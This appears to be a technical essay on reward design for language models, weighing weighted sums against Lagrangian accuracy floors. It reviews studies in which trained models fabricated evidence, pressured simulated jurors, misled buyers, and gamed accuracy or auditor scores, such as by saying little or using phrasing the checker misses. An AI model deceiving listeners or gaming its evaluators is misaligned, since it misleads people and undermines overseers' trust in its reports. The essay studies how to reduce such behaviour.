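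A random mixture of the two end policies would beat the middle one on both scores. The mixture is not the optimum at w = 0.5 because it is further from the starting policy, and the extra penalty outweighs its higher scores. A sweep at fixed β therefore compares policies at different distances from the starting policy, so a dent in the sweep is not evidence that the frontier is non-convex. In the original units, this dent is about a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy, far too small for most experiments to detect, but a real sweep could have a larger one.

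Fixing a limit on the KL divergence from the starting policy, instead of fixing β, removes the problem. KL divergence is a convex function of the reply probabilities, so a mixture of two policies within the limit is also within it, and the achievable averages form a convex set. In the example, lowering β to about 0.02 at w = 0.5 gives a policy with 47.6% A, 47.6% B and 4.8% C. Its KL divergence is 0.25, no more than those of the end policies, and its averages of 0.492 and 0.503 lie above the line between the end policies' averages.

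A low β has the drawback of making the result very sensitive to the weight. Raising w from 0.50 to 0.51 increases A's share from 50% to 88% at β = 0.01, but only from 34% to 35% at β = 0.5.

### Penalties for misaligned persuasion in simulated trials

Wei and colleagues tested a weighted reward on a persuasion task. They used 1,221 trials from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and kept 100 for testing. Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B plays the prosecutor, who receives a numbered list of evidence and addresses a juror three times. A larger Qwen model plays the juror and outputs a probability of guilt after each speech. The starting probability is 0.5 for a neutral juror and 0.1 for a stubborn one.

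Because the list is fixed, any witness, document or number that does not come from the case is easy to identify as a fabrication. The model that plays the juror also uses separate prompts to check the speeches for 11 misaligned strategies. Four distort the facts, for example by fabricating evidence or misrepresenting real evidence. The other seven put pressure on the juror, for example by telling it what to believe or misstating the burden of proof.

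In the basic runs, the reward was the change in the juror's belief plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Before training, the average change with a stubborn juror was 0.49 for Qwen3-4B and 0.37 for Qwen3-8B. After 100 training steps, both models reached 0.86, close to the maximum of 0.9. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, and the number of different misaligned strategies per trial rose by more than 25%. In a case about a sailor's stolen clothes, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a pub that were not in the evidence.

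The setup made such inventions unusually effective. The juror is instructed that the prosecutor may withhold evidence but that whatever the prosecutor reveals is true, and no defence lawyer speaks. The size of the increase may therefore not carry over to people.

Honest methods could also work. Across 8,800 conversations with the stubborn juror, logical appeals were associated with larger changes in belief, but so were fabrication and misrepresentation. A reward based only on belief change does not distinguish between honest and dishonest methods.

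Wei and colleagues then reduced the reward by 0.3 for each type of misaligned strategy that appeared in a trial. This is a weighted sum in which the second score is the number of these types instead of the share of accurate claims. The prompt in these runs also defined 31 permitted strategies and the 11 forbidden ones. Some models first learned to imitate clean demonstrations, speeches in which the auditor had found no misaligned strategy. The table shows the changes after 200 steps with a stubborn juror, presumably measured from the start of reinforcement learning.

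| Preparation | Model | Misaligned strategies per trial | Change in juror's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Qwen3-4B | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Prompt only | Qwen3-8B | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Prompt and demonstrations from GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3-4B | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Prompt and demonstrations from GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3-8B | −60.5% | +48.5% |

All four models became more persuasive and less prone to misaligned strategies. Their persuasiveness rose much less than in the basic runs, where the change in belief grew by about 76% for Qwen3-4B and 132% for Qwen3-8B. The comparison is rough because those runs used a different prompt and half as many steps.

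The demonstrations helped mainly in combination with the penalty. Before any reinforcement learning, the detailed prompt alone reduced misaligned strategies by 6.2% for Qwen3-4B and 13.8% for Qwen3-8B. Demonstrations from GPT-5.4-mini raised the reductions to 45.1% and 16.4%. When training then rewarded only the change in belief, the models quickly returned to misaligned strategies, although those that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini still used somewhat fewer of them. One model listed the forbidden strategies in its reasoning, wrote that it would avoid them and then presented an invented letter. Demonstrations that the models had generated themselves made little difference to the final results of penalty training.

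In the stolen clothes case, a penalised model argued from the real evidence, such as the constable finding the clothes under a bed. The juror's belief still reached 0.82 after the second speech. This is one selected example, but it shows that an honest argument could be persuasive in this case.

#### Repeated fabrications cost nothing

The auditor counts fabricated claims, but the reward subtracts the same 0.3 whether there is one or several. Suppose an honest case moves the juror by 0.40, one invented fact raises this to 0.60 and six raise it to 0.85. The rewards are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.55, so the model gets the highest reward by inventing six facts. If the penalty were 0.3 per fabrication, the reward for inventing six would be −0.95. An accuracy score also falls with each false claim. In replies with 20 claims, each false one lowers the weighted sum by k/20.

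Training with the penalty reduced coercive strategies more than distortive ones. This may be partly because repeating a strategy adds no further penalty, so one that gains from repetition can easily add more reward than the single 0.3 penalty removes.

#### Better detection did not reduce fabrication

Some fabrications may be mistakes. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether claims they had invented were true facts about the case. The models got worse at this as training went on, and they made more errors when asked mid-trial than when asked separately. The team therefore added a second training task, judging whether statements matched the evidence. Accuracy on this task became nearly perfect, but the reward still favoured making false claims, and the number of misaligned strategies per trial hardly changed. The penalty reduced misaligned strategies but did little to improve detection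 of false claims.

#### What the plotted frontier compares

Wei and colleagues plot persuasion against misaligned strategies and call the result a Pareto frontier. The points come from different prompts, demonstrations, training tasks and stages of training, so neighbouring points can differ in several ways at once. The only penalty weights are 0 and 0.3. The plot therefore cannot show what a weight of 0.1 would do or whether the frontier curves inward anywhere. Safe RLHF, a project on helpfulness and harmlessness, came closer to a systematic sweep of weights by comparing seven.

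The scores also depend on the auditor, which both sets the penalty and measures the outcome, so a model could learn to phrase things in ways that the auditor misses. When people reviewed the auditor's verdicts on 30 conversations, including some from penalised models, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts (Cohen's kappa 0.81). This is reassuring about the first 100 steps, but the main results come from step 200.

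### Rewarding a sale and true beliefs together

A second experiment measured the listener's false beliefs instead of the speaker's false statements. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B as a seller who tries to persuade a simulated buyer to visit a house. The house has or lacks five features, such as a garage and a basement. The measure, belief misalignment, is

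(distance from the truth after the conversation − distance before it) / number of the seller's messages,

where the distance adds up the errors in the buyer's beliefs about the five features. The published values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Because it tracks beliefs, this measure can also catch a statement that is literally true but misleading. Its correlation with 20 people's ratings of deception was 0.79, higher than for the four other measures tested.

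| Training | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Imitation of dialogues | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Imitation of filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO on task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO on low misalignment | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO on both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO on low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

KTO and PPO are training algorithms. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) learns from examples labelled desirable or undesirable, while PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) learns from the numerical reward given to each new conversation.

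The joint reward in the sixth row did worse on both scores than imitating filtered dialogues. Its lower task reward can't be attributed to combining the two goals, because KTO lowered task reward from 0.52 to 0.40 even when that was the only goal. Adding the second goal reduced misalignment from 0.44 to 0.29 without lowering task reward further.

KTO may also be a poor way to test weights. Its labels are binary, so changing k has an effect only if it moves a dialogue from one label to the other. PPO achieved by far the lowest misalignment, but the table has no run that trains PPO on both goals, so it doesn't show what a weighted sum could achieve with PPO.

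Abdulhai and colleagues highlight that PPO reduced misalignment by 77.6% compared with the standard instruction-tuned Llama model, whose misalignment score was 0.49. They describe the loss in task performance as not significant, but PPO's task reward was 0.40, about a quarter below the instruction-tuned model's 0.53. That loss is substantial if it is real, though individual scores vary widely, with standard deviations above 0.2.

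### Why accuracy alone rewards saying little

In both experiments the second score penalised something bad. A score for the share of accurate claims has a further weakness because a model can raise it by leaving out everything uncertain.

Suppose a model could make four claims that are true with probabilities of 95%, 90%, 80% and 60%. If it makes only the first, the expected share of true claims is 95%. Adding the others in order lowers that share to 92.5%, 88.3% and 81.3%. A claim raises the expected share only if it is more likely to be true than the average of the claims already in the reply, so the reply that scores best on accuracy makes only the first claim.

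A persuasion reward works against this, since replies with more checkable claims tend to persuade more. But at high k, the accuracy term can outweigh it. Suppose a fourth reply has one true claim, 100% accuracy and 4 points of persuasion. It is 2 points less persuasive than B but 5 percentage points more accurate, so when k exceeds 2/0.05 = 40 it gets the higher reward, and training favours a reply that tells the listener almost nothing.

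Research on factual accuracy in long answers has dealt with the same problem by adding more terms. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, use the reward

F/(T + 1) + λ · ln(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0),

where T is the number of claims and F the number that a fact-checker supports. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The λ term rewards detail, and the μ term is meant to keep the answer relevant and helpful.

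Adding 1 to the denominator of the first term avoids division by zero, but it also lowers the score of very short answers. In the example with four possible claims, the expected values of F/(T + 1) for answers with one, two, three and four claims are 0.475, 0.617, 0.663 and 0.650, so this term is highest with three claims instead of one. With λ = 0.1, the detail term is just large enough for the fourth claim to raise the total reward, although that claim has a 40% chance of being false.

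Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several sets of weights and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The win rate is how often a separate judge preferred the trained models' answers to the original model's.

| λ (detail) | μ (relevance) | Accurate claims | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
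| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Without the relevance term, the model learned another shortcut. Asked in an early experiment who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. A small reward for detail made this worse, raising accuracy and the number of supported claims while the win rate fell to 36.9%. With the relevance term, increasing λ from 0 to 0.1 lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points and the win rate by 8.7 points. The main loss from the extra detail was in relevance.

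Other rewards discourage length. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a penalty for long answers with scores for factuality, general quality and format. Which correction a developer needs depends on what the rest of the reward already encourages. Persuasion and the number of claims tend to rise together, and *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that positively correlated rewards increase each other's influence on the total. Adding a detail term to a persuasion reward could therefore increase persuasion's influence, and the developer would have to raise k to compensate.

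An independent comparison gives reason for caution about these rewards. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five published methods, including that of Chen and colleagues. None was significantly better than the untrained model, apart from one small gain for Chen and colleagues' method and a misleading gain caused by very short answers. Their run with Chen and colleagues' reward used a tenth of the original training steps, so it is weak evidence against the original result.

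The very short answers came from FAITH, a method that rewards correct answers to short questions. On requests for biographies, its answers contained an average of 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model, yet its share of accurate claims was the highest of all the methods, at 37.4%. On a set of general instructions, FAITH scored 10.1% when answers without claims counted as zero and 78.1% when they were excluded. Only the first convention would penalize such answers in training.

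Amatya and colleagues also found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies from the model trained with Chen and colleagues' reward. The reward rose with the number of such claims. The other methods that produced long answers had at least as many, so the reward may have failed to remove irrelevant claims rather than caused them.

The automatic fact-checker also makes errors. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the checker was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It counts a true claim as false if a web search does not confirm it, so a larger k also makes the model avoid true facts that are hard to look up.

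## Accuracy floors enforced with a Lagrange multiplier

A developer who trains on a weighted sum chooses k and finds out afterwards how accurate the model has become. With an accuracy floor, the developer chooses the accuracy and training finds the weight. The problem is to

maximise P(π) subject to Acc(π) ≥ c,

where P(π) is the policy's average persuasion, Acc(π) its average accuracy and c the floor. Replies A, B and C again have 12, 6 and 8 points of persuasion and 60%, 95% and 80% accuracy, and c is 80% unless stated otherwise.

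### How the multiplier changes during training

The usual method moves the floor into the objective, which gives a function known as the Lagrangian:

L(π, k) = P(π) + k × [Acc(π) − c], with k ≥ 0.

Here k is the Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between two steps. With k held fixed, it improves the policy on L. The term k × c is the same for every policy, so this step is ordinary training on persuasion + k × accuracy. Training then measures the policy's accuracy and updates the weight:

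new k = max(0, k + η × [c − Acc(π)]),

where η is a step size. The weight rises in proportion to the shortfall and falls when the policy exceeds the floor. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025) uses this alternation to train language models that write database queries, with GRPO for the policy step.

Taking the maximum with 0 keeps k from becoming negative, which would reward false claims. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, point out that an earlier method omitted this step and may therefore solve a different problem.

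Suppose η = 20 and each policy step finds the best reply for the current k. Each round with A then raises k by 20 × 0.20 = 4, and each round with B lowers it by 20 × 0.15 = 3.

| Round | k | Best reply | Accuracy | Change in k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 60% | +4 |
| 2 | 4 | A | 60% | +4 |
| 3 | 8 | A | 60% | +4 |
| 4 | 12 | A | 60% | +4 |
| 5 | 16 | A | 60% | +4 |
| 6 | 20 | B | 95% | −3 |
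| 7 | 17 | A | 60% | +4 |
| 8 | 21 | B | 95% | −3 |
| 9 | 18 | B | 95% | −3 |
| 10 | 15 | A | 60% | +4 |
| 11 | 19 | B | 95% | −3 |
| 12 | 16 | A | 60% | +4 |

In round 13, k is 20 again, and rounds 6 to 12 repeat from there. C never appears, and each cycle contains three rounds of A and four of B, so its averages are 8.57 points and 80%, the same as for the mixture of 3/7 A and 4/7 B.

### The duality gap

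If a policy meets the floor, the bracket in the Lagrangian is at least 0, so L is at least as large as the policy's persuasion. For any k, the highest value of L is therefore an upper bound on the persuasion of every policy that meets the floor. In the example this bound is

d(k) = max(12 − 0.2k, 6 + 0.15k, 8),

with one entry each for A, B and C. C's entry is always 8 because its accuracy is exactly 80%.

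The bound is lowest, at 8.57, when k = 17.14, the threshold between A and B found earlier. A mixture of 3/7 A and 4/7 B meets the floor and achieves 8.57, so no policy can do better. If the model must send everyone the same reply, the best it can do is C, with 8 points. The difference of 0.57 is the duality gap for this deterministic choice, which is the distance between the lowest upper bound and the best achievable value. C fell short of A and B by this same amount at the threshold in the weighted sum, so no value of the multiplier selects it.

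The same multiplier solves the problem for every floor c between 60% and 95%. Only the share of A changes with the floor. It equals (0.95 − c)/0.35, which is 3/7 for a floor of 80% and 1/7 for a floor of 90%. The floor therefore determines a specific point on the line between A and B, which a fixed weight cannot do.

The multiplier also shows how much persuasion is lost by raising the floor. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), which applies thresholds during text generation, interprets the multiplier as the sensitivity of the objective to the threshold. In the example, raising the floor by 1 percentage point lowers persuasion by 0.17 points.

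### Why training can oscillate

The updates above found the right weight, but no single round produced the right policy. Stopping in round 11 gives a model that sends everyone B, and stopping in round 12 gives one that sends everyone A. A smaller step doesn't solve this, because the best reply still switches completely whenever k crosses the threshold, even at η = 2, where k stays within about 0.4 of 17.14 once it gets there.

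*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) studies the same problem with an agent that moves between three places. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two places and as much time as possible in the other. At the optimal multipliers, every policy scores the same, so the multipliers can't be used to choose one. In a simulation, the policy kept switching between never staying at one of the required places and always staying there, while its time there averaged exactly one third.

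Real training also takes time to respond to a new weight. In another of their simulations, the multiplier crossed the threshold after about 382,000 runs, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000. The multiplier kept rising in between, which made the swings larger.

#### Averaging the policies

A developer can save the models from different rounds and choose one at random for each conversation. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) analyses an algorithm that returns such a mixture, with equal probability for every round. In the example, the early rounds of A lower the mixture's accuracy, which is 71.7% after 12 rounds and 78.7% after 75.

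This means averaging the policies' reply probabilities. Averaging the networks' parameters can give a quite different policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider it impractical to store every round's parameters, but with a single floor, two saved models are enough, here one that sends A and one that sends B.

They propose training a policy that takes the multiplier as an input and continuing to update the multiplier after deployment. Over time, average accuracy meets the floor, and average reward comes within η × B²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest possible distance from the floor. With η = 20 and B = 0.2, the gap is at most 0.4 points. For a persuading model, updating the multiplier after deployment would require fact-checking live conversations. The listeners in the first five rounds would also all get A.

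#### Damping the swings

Another option is to use the weight k + κ × [c − Acc(π)] in the policy step, so that it depends on the current shortfall as well as past ones. With k = 17.14 and κ = 20, the weight is 19.14 when accuracy is 70%, which moves the policy towards B, and 15.14 when accuracy is 90%, which moves it towards A. Gradual training can therefore settle at the mixture.

*L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) enforces requirements with logarithmic barriers. In its basic form, a barrier adds b × ln[Acc(π) − c] to the objective. This term falls without limit as accuracy approaches the floor from above. In the example, the best policy is a mixture of A and B whose accuracy exceeds the floor by b/17.14. At b = 0.1, it has 80.6% accuracy and 8.47 points, which is 0.1 points less than the best policy exactly at the floor.

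#### Adding a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the reply probabilities change gradually with k. For equal starting probabilities and β = 1, the policy meets the floor exactly at k = 17.96, where it sends reply A 33.3% of the time, B 44.5% and C 22.2%. Its persuasion is 8.44 points, slightly less than the mixture's 8.57, because the penalty keeps some probability on C. The updates with η = 20 now settle, with accuracy reaching 79.3% in round 9 and continuing towards 80%.

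A weak penalty requires smaller steps. At β = 0.1, a step size of 20 turns a small error in k into one about five times as large in the opposite direction, and k converges only if the step size is below about 6.7.

Huang and colleagues show that the penalty also makes it possible to calculate the multiplier before training. The upper bound now has the formula

D(k) = β × average over conversations of ln(average over the starting model's replies of exp{[persuasion + k × (accuracy − c)]/β}).

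A developer can sample replies from the starting model once, score them, and find the k that minimises D. The developer then trains a single model with that weight. The minimum is unique if some policy exceeds the floor and accuracy varies among replies to the same prompt. In the example with β = 1, the formula gives 17.96 without any training.

At β = 1, a reply that scores 10 points higher on persuasion than another with the same accuracy counts about 22,000 times as much in the calculation. If the starting model rarely produces such persuasive replies, the sample may miss them and give the wrong multiplier.

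### What the duality theorems assume

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero for a broad class of multi-step problems. The theorem requires that scores are bounded, that the policy is free to use any reply probabilities, and that at least one policy exceeds every floor. The last requirement is called Slater's condition, and B satisfies it in the example. The proof uses the earlier convexity argument to show that the best achievable reward is a concave function of the floor.

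When the gap is zero, some weight gives the correct best value, but training with that weight can still produce a policy that misses the floor. At k = 17.14, for example, A alone has the highest possible value of L but misses the floor by 20 percentage points.

For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues assume that the network can imitate any policy closely. If the absolute differences in reply probabilities add up to at most ε in every situation, the loss for a single reply is at most

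(largest persuasion score + multiplier × largest accuracy score) × ε.

With ε = 0.01, the bound is (12 + 17.14) × 0.01 = 0.29 points, about half the difference between the mixture and C. In problems with many steps, the bound grows as later rewards count for more. They also tested coarser policies on a simulated agent that had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap grew as the policies became coarser, and the coarsest ones failed to learn the task.

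Their convergence result also assumes that the training algorithm comes within a fixed error of the best policy for every multiplier. This is hard to check for a language model, which may rarely sample the replies it would need to learn.

*ConstrainedSQL* bounds the gap for language models specifically, provided that some setting of the model's parameters exceeds the floors. The gap depends mainly on how well the parameters can represent the necessary policies, and it disappears if they can do so perfectly. According to Du and colleagues, *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) focuses on the same source of error.

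Du and colleagues' own theorem accounts for errors in the data. The mixture's loss in reward and its violation of the limit shrink with more rounds, more human judgements and broader coverage in the training data. It does not cover policies restricted to what a particular network can represent. One of the two versions they tested also keeps the multiplier fixed, so its results provide little evidence about the multiplier updates.

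The duality gap can be positive when the developer requires good performance under the least favourable assumptions. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example in which the probabilities of moving between states are uncertain and the policy must do well in the worst case. The gap in this example is positive, but it is zero when the uncertainty is removed. A similar problem could arise in long conversations if a floor had to hold for every plausible model of how listeners respond.

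### Floors on averages, topics, conversations and replies

An 80% accuracy floor can be weak or strict depending on what it applies to. Suppose the receptive and resistant listeners from the weighted-sum example are now the same people discussing two equally common topics, and they are open to persuasion on one but hold firm views on the other. As before, each reply scores a third as much for persuasion on the firm topic and is equally accurate on both.

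| The 80% floor applies to | Open topic | Firm topic | Average persuasion | Lowest average for a topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations together | 6/7 A, 1/7 B | B | 6.57 | 65% |
| Each topic | 3/7 A, 4/7 B | 3/7 A, 4/7 B | 5.71 | 80% |
| Each reply | C | C | 5.33 | 80% |

Like the fixed k in that example, an overall accuracy floor concentrates false claims on the people they persuade most. Accurate replies on the firm topic offset false claims on the open topic when overall accuracy is measured, but the people on the open topic don't benefit from that accuracy.

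Floors for each topic prevent this, but each needs its own multiplier and enough conversations to measure accuracy. With the mixture of A and B, individual accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 17.3 percentage points, so an average over 64 replies has a standard error of 2.2 points. Dividing those replies among ten topics raises the standard error to 6.8 points per topic, and changes in the multipliers are then largely due to chance.

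Limiting either kind of average does not protect individual listeners. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) trained a model under a limit of 0 on average harmfulness. The best version averaged −0.58, just within the limit, but its scores varied by ±16.70. If that figure is a standard deviation and the scores were roughly normally distributed, about 49% of replies exceeded the limit.

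Like the earlier 75% rule, a floor of 80% on every reply excludes A and selects C, so it can reach the dent in the frontier. In longer exchanges, a floor on the conversation's average accuracy is weaker than a floor on each reply. If one message has 6 accurate claims out of 10 and the next has 10 out of 10, the conversation averages 80%, but a listener who leaves after the first message has received four false claims and no corrections.

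Du and colleagues note that a limit on every possible reply is hard to enforce with a neural network, so they and others limit the average instead. A KL penalty also keeps reply A possible, so training alone can't rule it out. The developer would have to check each reply before sending it.

A compromise is to require that at least 95% of replies reach 80% accuracy. This compliance rate is the average of a score that is one for replies that reach 80% and zero for the rest, so the duality results apply. The best policy sends C 95% of the time and A 5% of the time, for an average of 8.2 points of persuasion, and the multiplier is 4. With any larger weight on compliance, C is the single best reply.

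### A floor on pooled accuracy

A floor removes the difficulty of the inward bend that can appear when accuracy is pooled across conversations. Pooled accuracy is at least c when

expected accurate claims / expected claims ≥ c.

As long as the expected number of claims is positive, multiplying by it gives

expected accurate claims − c × expected claims ≥ 0.

The left side of the constraint is an average over conversations, so it is linear in the policy's reply probabilities. Training can score each conversation by its number of accurate claims minus c times its total number of claims, and weight that score by the Lagrange multiplier.

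The earlier policy that makes 25 claims, of which 15.5 are accurate on average, has 12 points of persuasion. The one that makes 5 claims, of which 4.5 are accurate on average, has 6. With c = 70%, their scores on the linear constraint are 15.5 − 17.5 = −2 and 4.5 − 3.5 = 1. A mixture that uses the more persuasive policy one third of the time meets the floor and averages 8 points of persuasion.

The third policy in that example has 9 points and 70% pooled accuracy, which puts it on the inward bend. Its constraint score is 0, so its value in the Lagrangian is 9 at every k. The other two have values of 12 − 2k and 6 + k, so the third policy is best for every k between 1.5 and 3, and the multiplier method can find it without mixing. If training instead added k times pooled accuracy to persuasion, it would not be best at any k.

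The linear form also changes the incentive to say little. Each true claim adds 1 − c and each false one subtracts c, so another claim helps meet the floor if its probability of being true exceeds c. With c = 80%, a reply with one true claim scores 0.2, while B, with 19 true claims out of 20, scores 3. A reply without claims scores 0 and needs no special rule. However, a model can offset a serious falsehood by adding several trivial true claims.

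### When a floor is preferable to a fixed weight

The strongest reason to use a floor is that the developer can set the requirement in units they understand. Paternain and colleagues argue that specifying a constraint is often much simpler than choosing weights, because a weight has no straightforward relationship to the performance it produces. The developer also doesn't have to change the floor when the scale of the persuasion score changes, because the multiplier adjusts during training.

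However, the floor guarantees accuracy only as the fact-checker measures it. *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (2026), which treats properties such as faithfulness as constraints on an average, warns that such scores tend to be sparse and give noisy training signals. In the example, a standard error of 2.2 percentage points in measured accuracy moves the multiplier by about 0.4 per round at η = 20, which is enough to change the best reply when k is near the threshold.

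Random errors in measured accuracy largely average out over many rounds, but systematic ones do not. In Amatya and colleagues' sample, the checker was wrong about 3% of the claims it accepted and 35% of those it rejected. At those rates, a measured accuracy of 80% would correspond to a true accuracy of 0.97 × 80% + 0.35 × 20% = 84.6%. The model would meet a stricter floor than intended and lose about 0.8 points of persuasion. Overestimating accuracy is more dangerous, because a model can meet the floor by making false claims that the checker tends to accept.

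A floor can also be impossible to meet. If the developer sets c = 97% and B is the most accurate reply available, the shortfall never disappears and k grows without limit, adding at least 0.4 per round at η = 20. Du and colleagues cap the multiplier, using a bound calculated from any policy known to exceed the floor:

(best achievable reward − that policy's reward) / its margin above the floor.

For a floor of 80% and B as the known policy, the bound is (8.57 − 6)/0.15 = 17.14, and the cap would be twice that, 34.3. A multiplier that stays at its cap may mean that c is too high or that training is failing to find accurate replies.

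A model may also meet a very high floor in an unhelpful way. If it can send the earlier reply with a single true claim, it meets the 97% floor by sending that reply to 40% of listeners and B to the rest. The reported accuracy is then exactly 97%, but the listeners who get the single-claim reply learn almost nothing.

Finally, a floor gives no reward for accuracy above c. If the most persuasive policy already meets the floor, k falls to 0, and training will lower accuracy as far as the floor for even a tiny gain in persuasion. A developer who values the extra accuracy can keep the floor and also add a small fixed weight on accuracy to the reward. With a fixed weight of 5 and a floor of 80%, the multiplier settles at 12.14 instead of 17.14, and the best policy is still the same mixture. The fixed weight changes the best policy only when the floor is not binding.

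## What training for helpfulness and harmlessness showed about weights and constraints

Before the persuasion experiments of 2025 and 2026, developers faced a similar conflict when training chat assistants to be both helpful and harmless. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer is helpful in a narrow sense but clearly harmful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) treated harmlessness as a constraint and enforced it with a Lagrange multiplier.

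### Separate labels and a limit on average harm

Seventy crowdworkers first marked each answer as safe or harmful. A safe answer had to pose no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and misinformation. The workers then compared answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

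The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model, and the harmlessness comparisons trained a cost model, whose score rises with harm. A harmlessness comparison shows only which of two answers is more harmful, and both may be safe. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the cost model on the safe and harmful labels, so that harmful answers score above zero and safe ones below.

They first stated the constraint for every answer: no answer may have a cost above zero. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, they replaced it with a limit on the average:

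average cost + d ≤ 0,

where d is a safety margin, set to 0 in the first round of training and 3 in the later ones. As with accuracy floors, the average is a weaker requirement: one very safe answer with a cost of −10 can offset two harmful answers with costs of 5.

The multiplier λ on cost follows the same principle as the one for an accuracy floor, but the update applies to its logarithm, so λ never reaches zero:

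ln(new λ) = ln λ + α × λ × (average cost + d),

where α is a step size.

Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions. Each round used new labels, a new reward model and a new cost model. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for prompts that still drew harmful answers and added them to the training set.

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In ratings based on people's pairwise comparisons, the final model scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, which correspond to expected win rates of about 89% and 80%.

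These results reflect the whole procedure. The new prompts, labels and cost models could also have reduced harm with a fixed weight, but Dai and colleagues don't report a fixed-weight model trained through all three rounds.

### Does an adaptive multiplier beat every fixed weight?

To test the adaptive multiplier, Dai and colleagues also trained models on reward − ν × cost with seven fixed values of ν: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and for harmlessness. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but smaller improvements than the adaptive multiplier.

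This is hard to reconcile with the theory. With a KL penalty, every fixed weight has a single best policy, given by the formula derived earlier for weighted sums. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives the same formula for any fixed value of the multiplier ν. So if ν settles at 1.4, a run with ν fixed at 1.4 and the same KL penalty has the same optimum.

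Gaps between the seven weights do not explain the result either, because no policy can beat the optimum of a weighted sum on every score. With a KL penalty, the only exception is a policy further from the starting model.

One possible explanation is that the KL penalties differed. With the adaptive multiplier, Dai and colleagues divided the training loss by 1 + λ, so the model in effect maximised

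(reward − λ × cost)/(1 + λ) − (β/2) × KL.

They do not mention this division for the fixed weights. If those runs used the standard penalty of β × KL, the penalty was weaker than with an adaptive multiplier of the same size, by a factor of 5.5 at ν = 10 and about 50 at ν = 100. The models with high weights could then have drifted far from the starting model and exploited errors in the cost model. But at a weight of 1 the two formulas are equivalent, so a weaker penalty cannot explain why that run did worse.

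The training path may also matter. The multiplier started at 1 in the first round and changed during training. Training stops after a limited number of steps, so the final model depends on all the weights it was trained with. This could help or hurt, especially if the multiplier oscillates, as it can with an accuracy floor. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) had already reported this oscillation, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls it a broadly recognised challenge.

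To reduce the oscillation, Li and colleagues' method predicts the next change in both the policy and the multiplier and uses these predictions to correct each update. They prove that the last policy, not just the average over training, converges to the optimum if training can choose any reply probabilities. When the policy is a neural network, they prove that it converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum.

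Dai and colleagues argue that the multiplier prevents over-optimisation. A high fixed weight keeps rewarding lower costs after the answers are safe, whereas the adaptive multiplier falls when the average cost is below the limit. This is an advantage over a fixed weight that is too high. But once the multiplier has settled, it rewards lower costs just as much as a fixed weight of the same value.

Finally, win rates measure how often an answer is better, not by how much, so they differ from the average scores the models were trained to improve. Suppose one model improves on Alpaca-7B by 1 point on each of four prompts, while another improves by 8 points on one prompt and is 1 point worse on the other three. The second model has the higher average gain, 1.25 points instead of 1, but its win rate is 25% instead of 100%.

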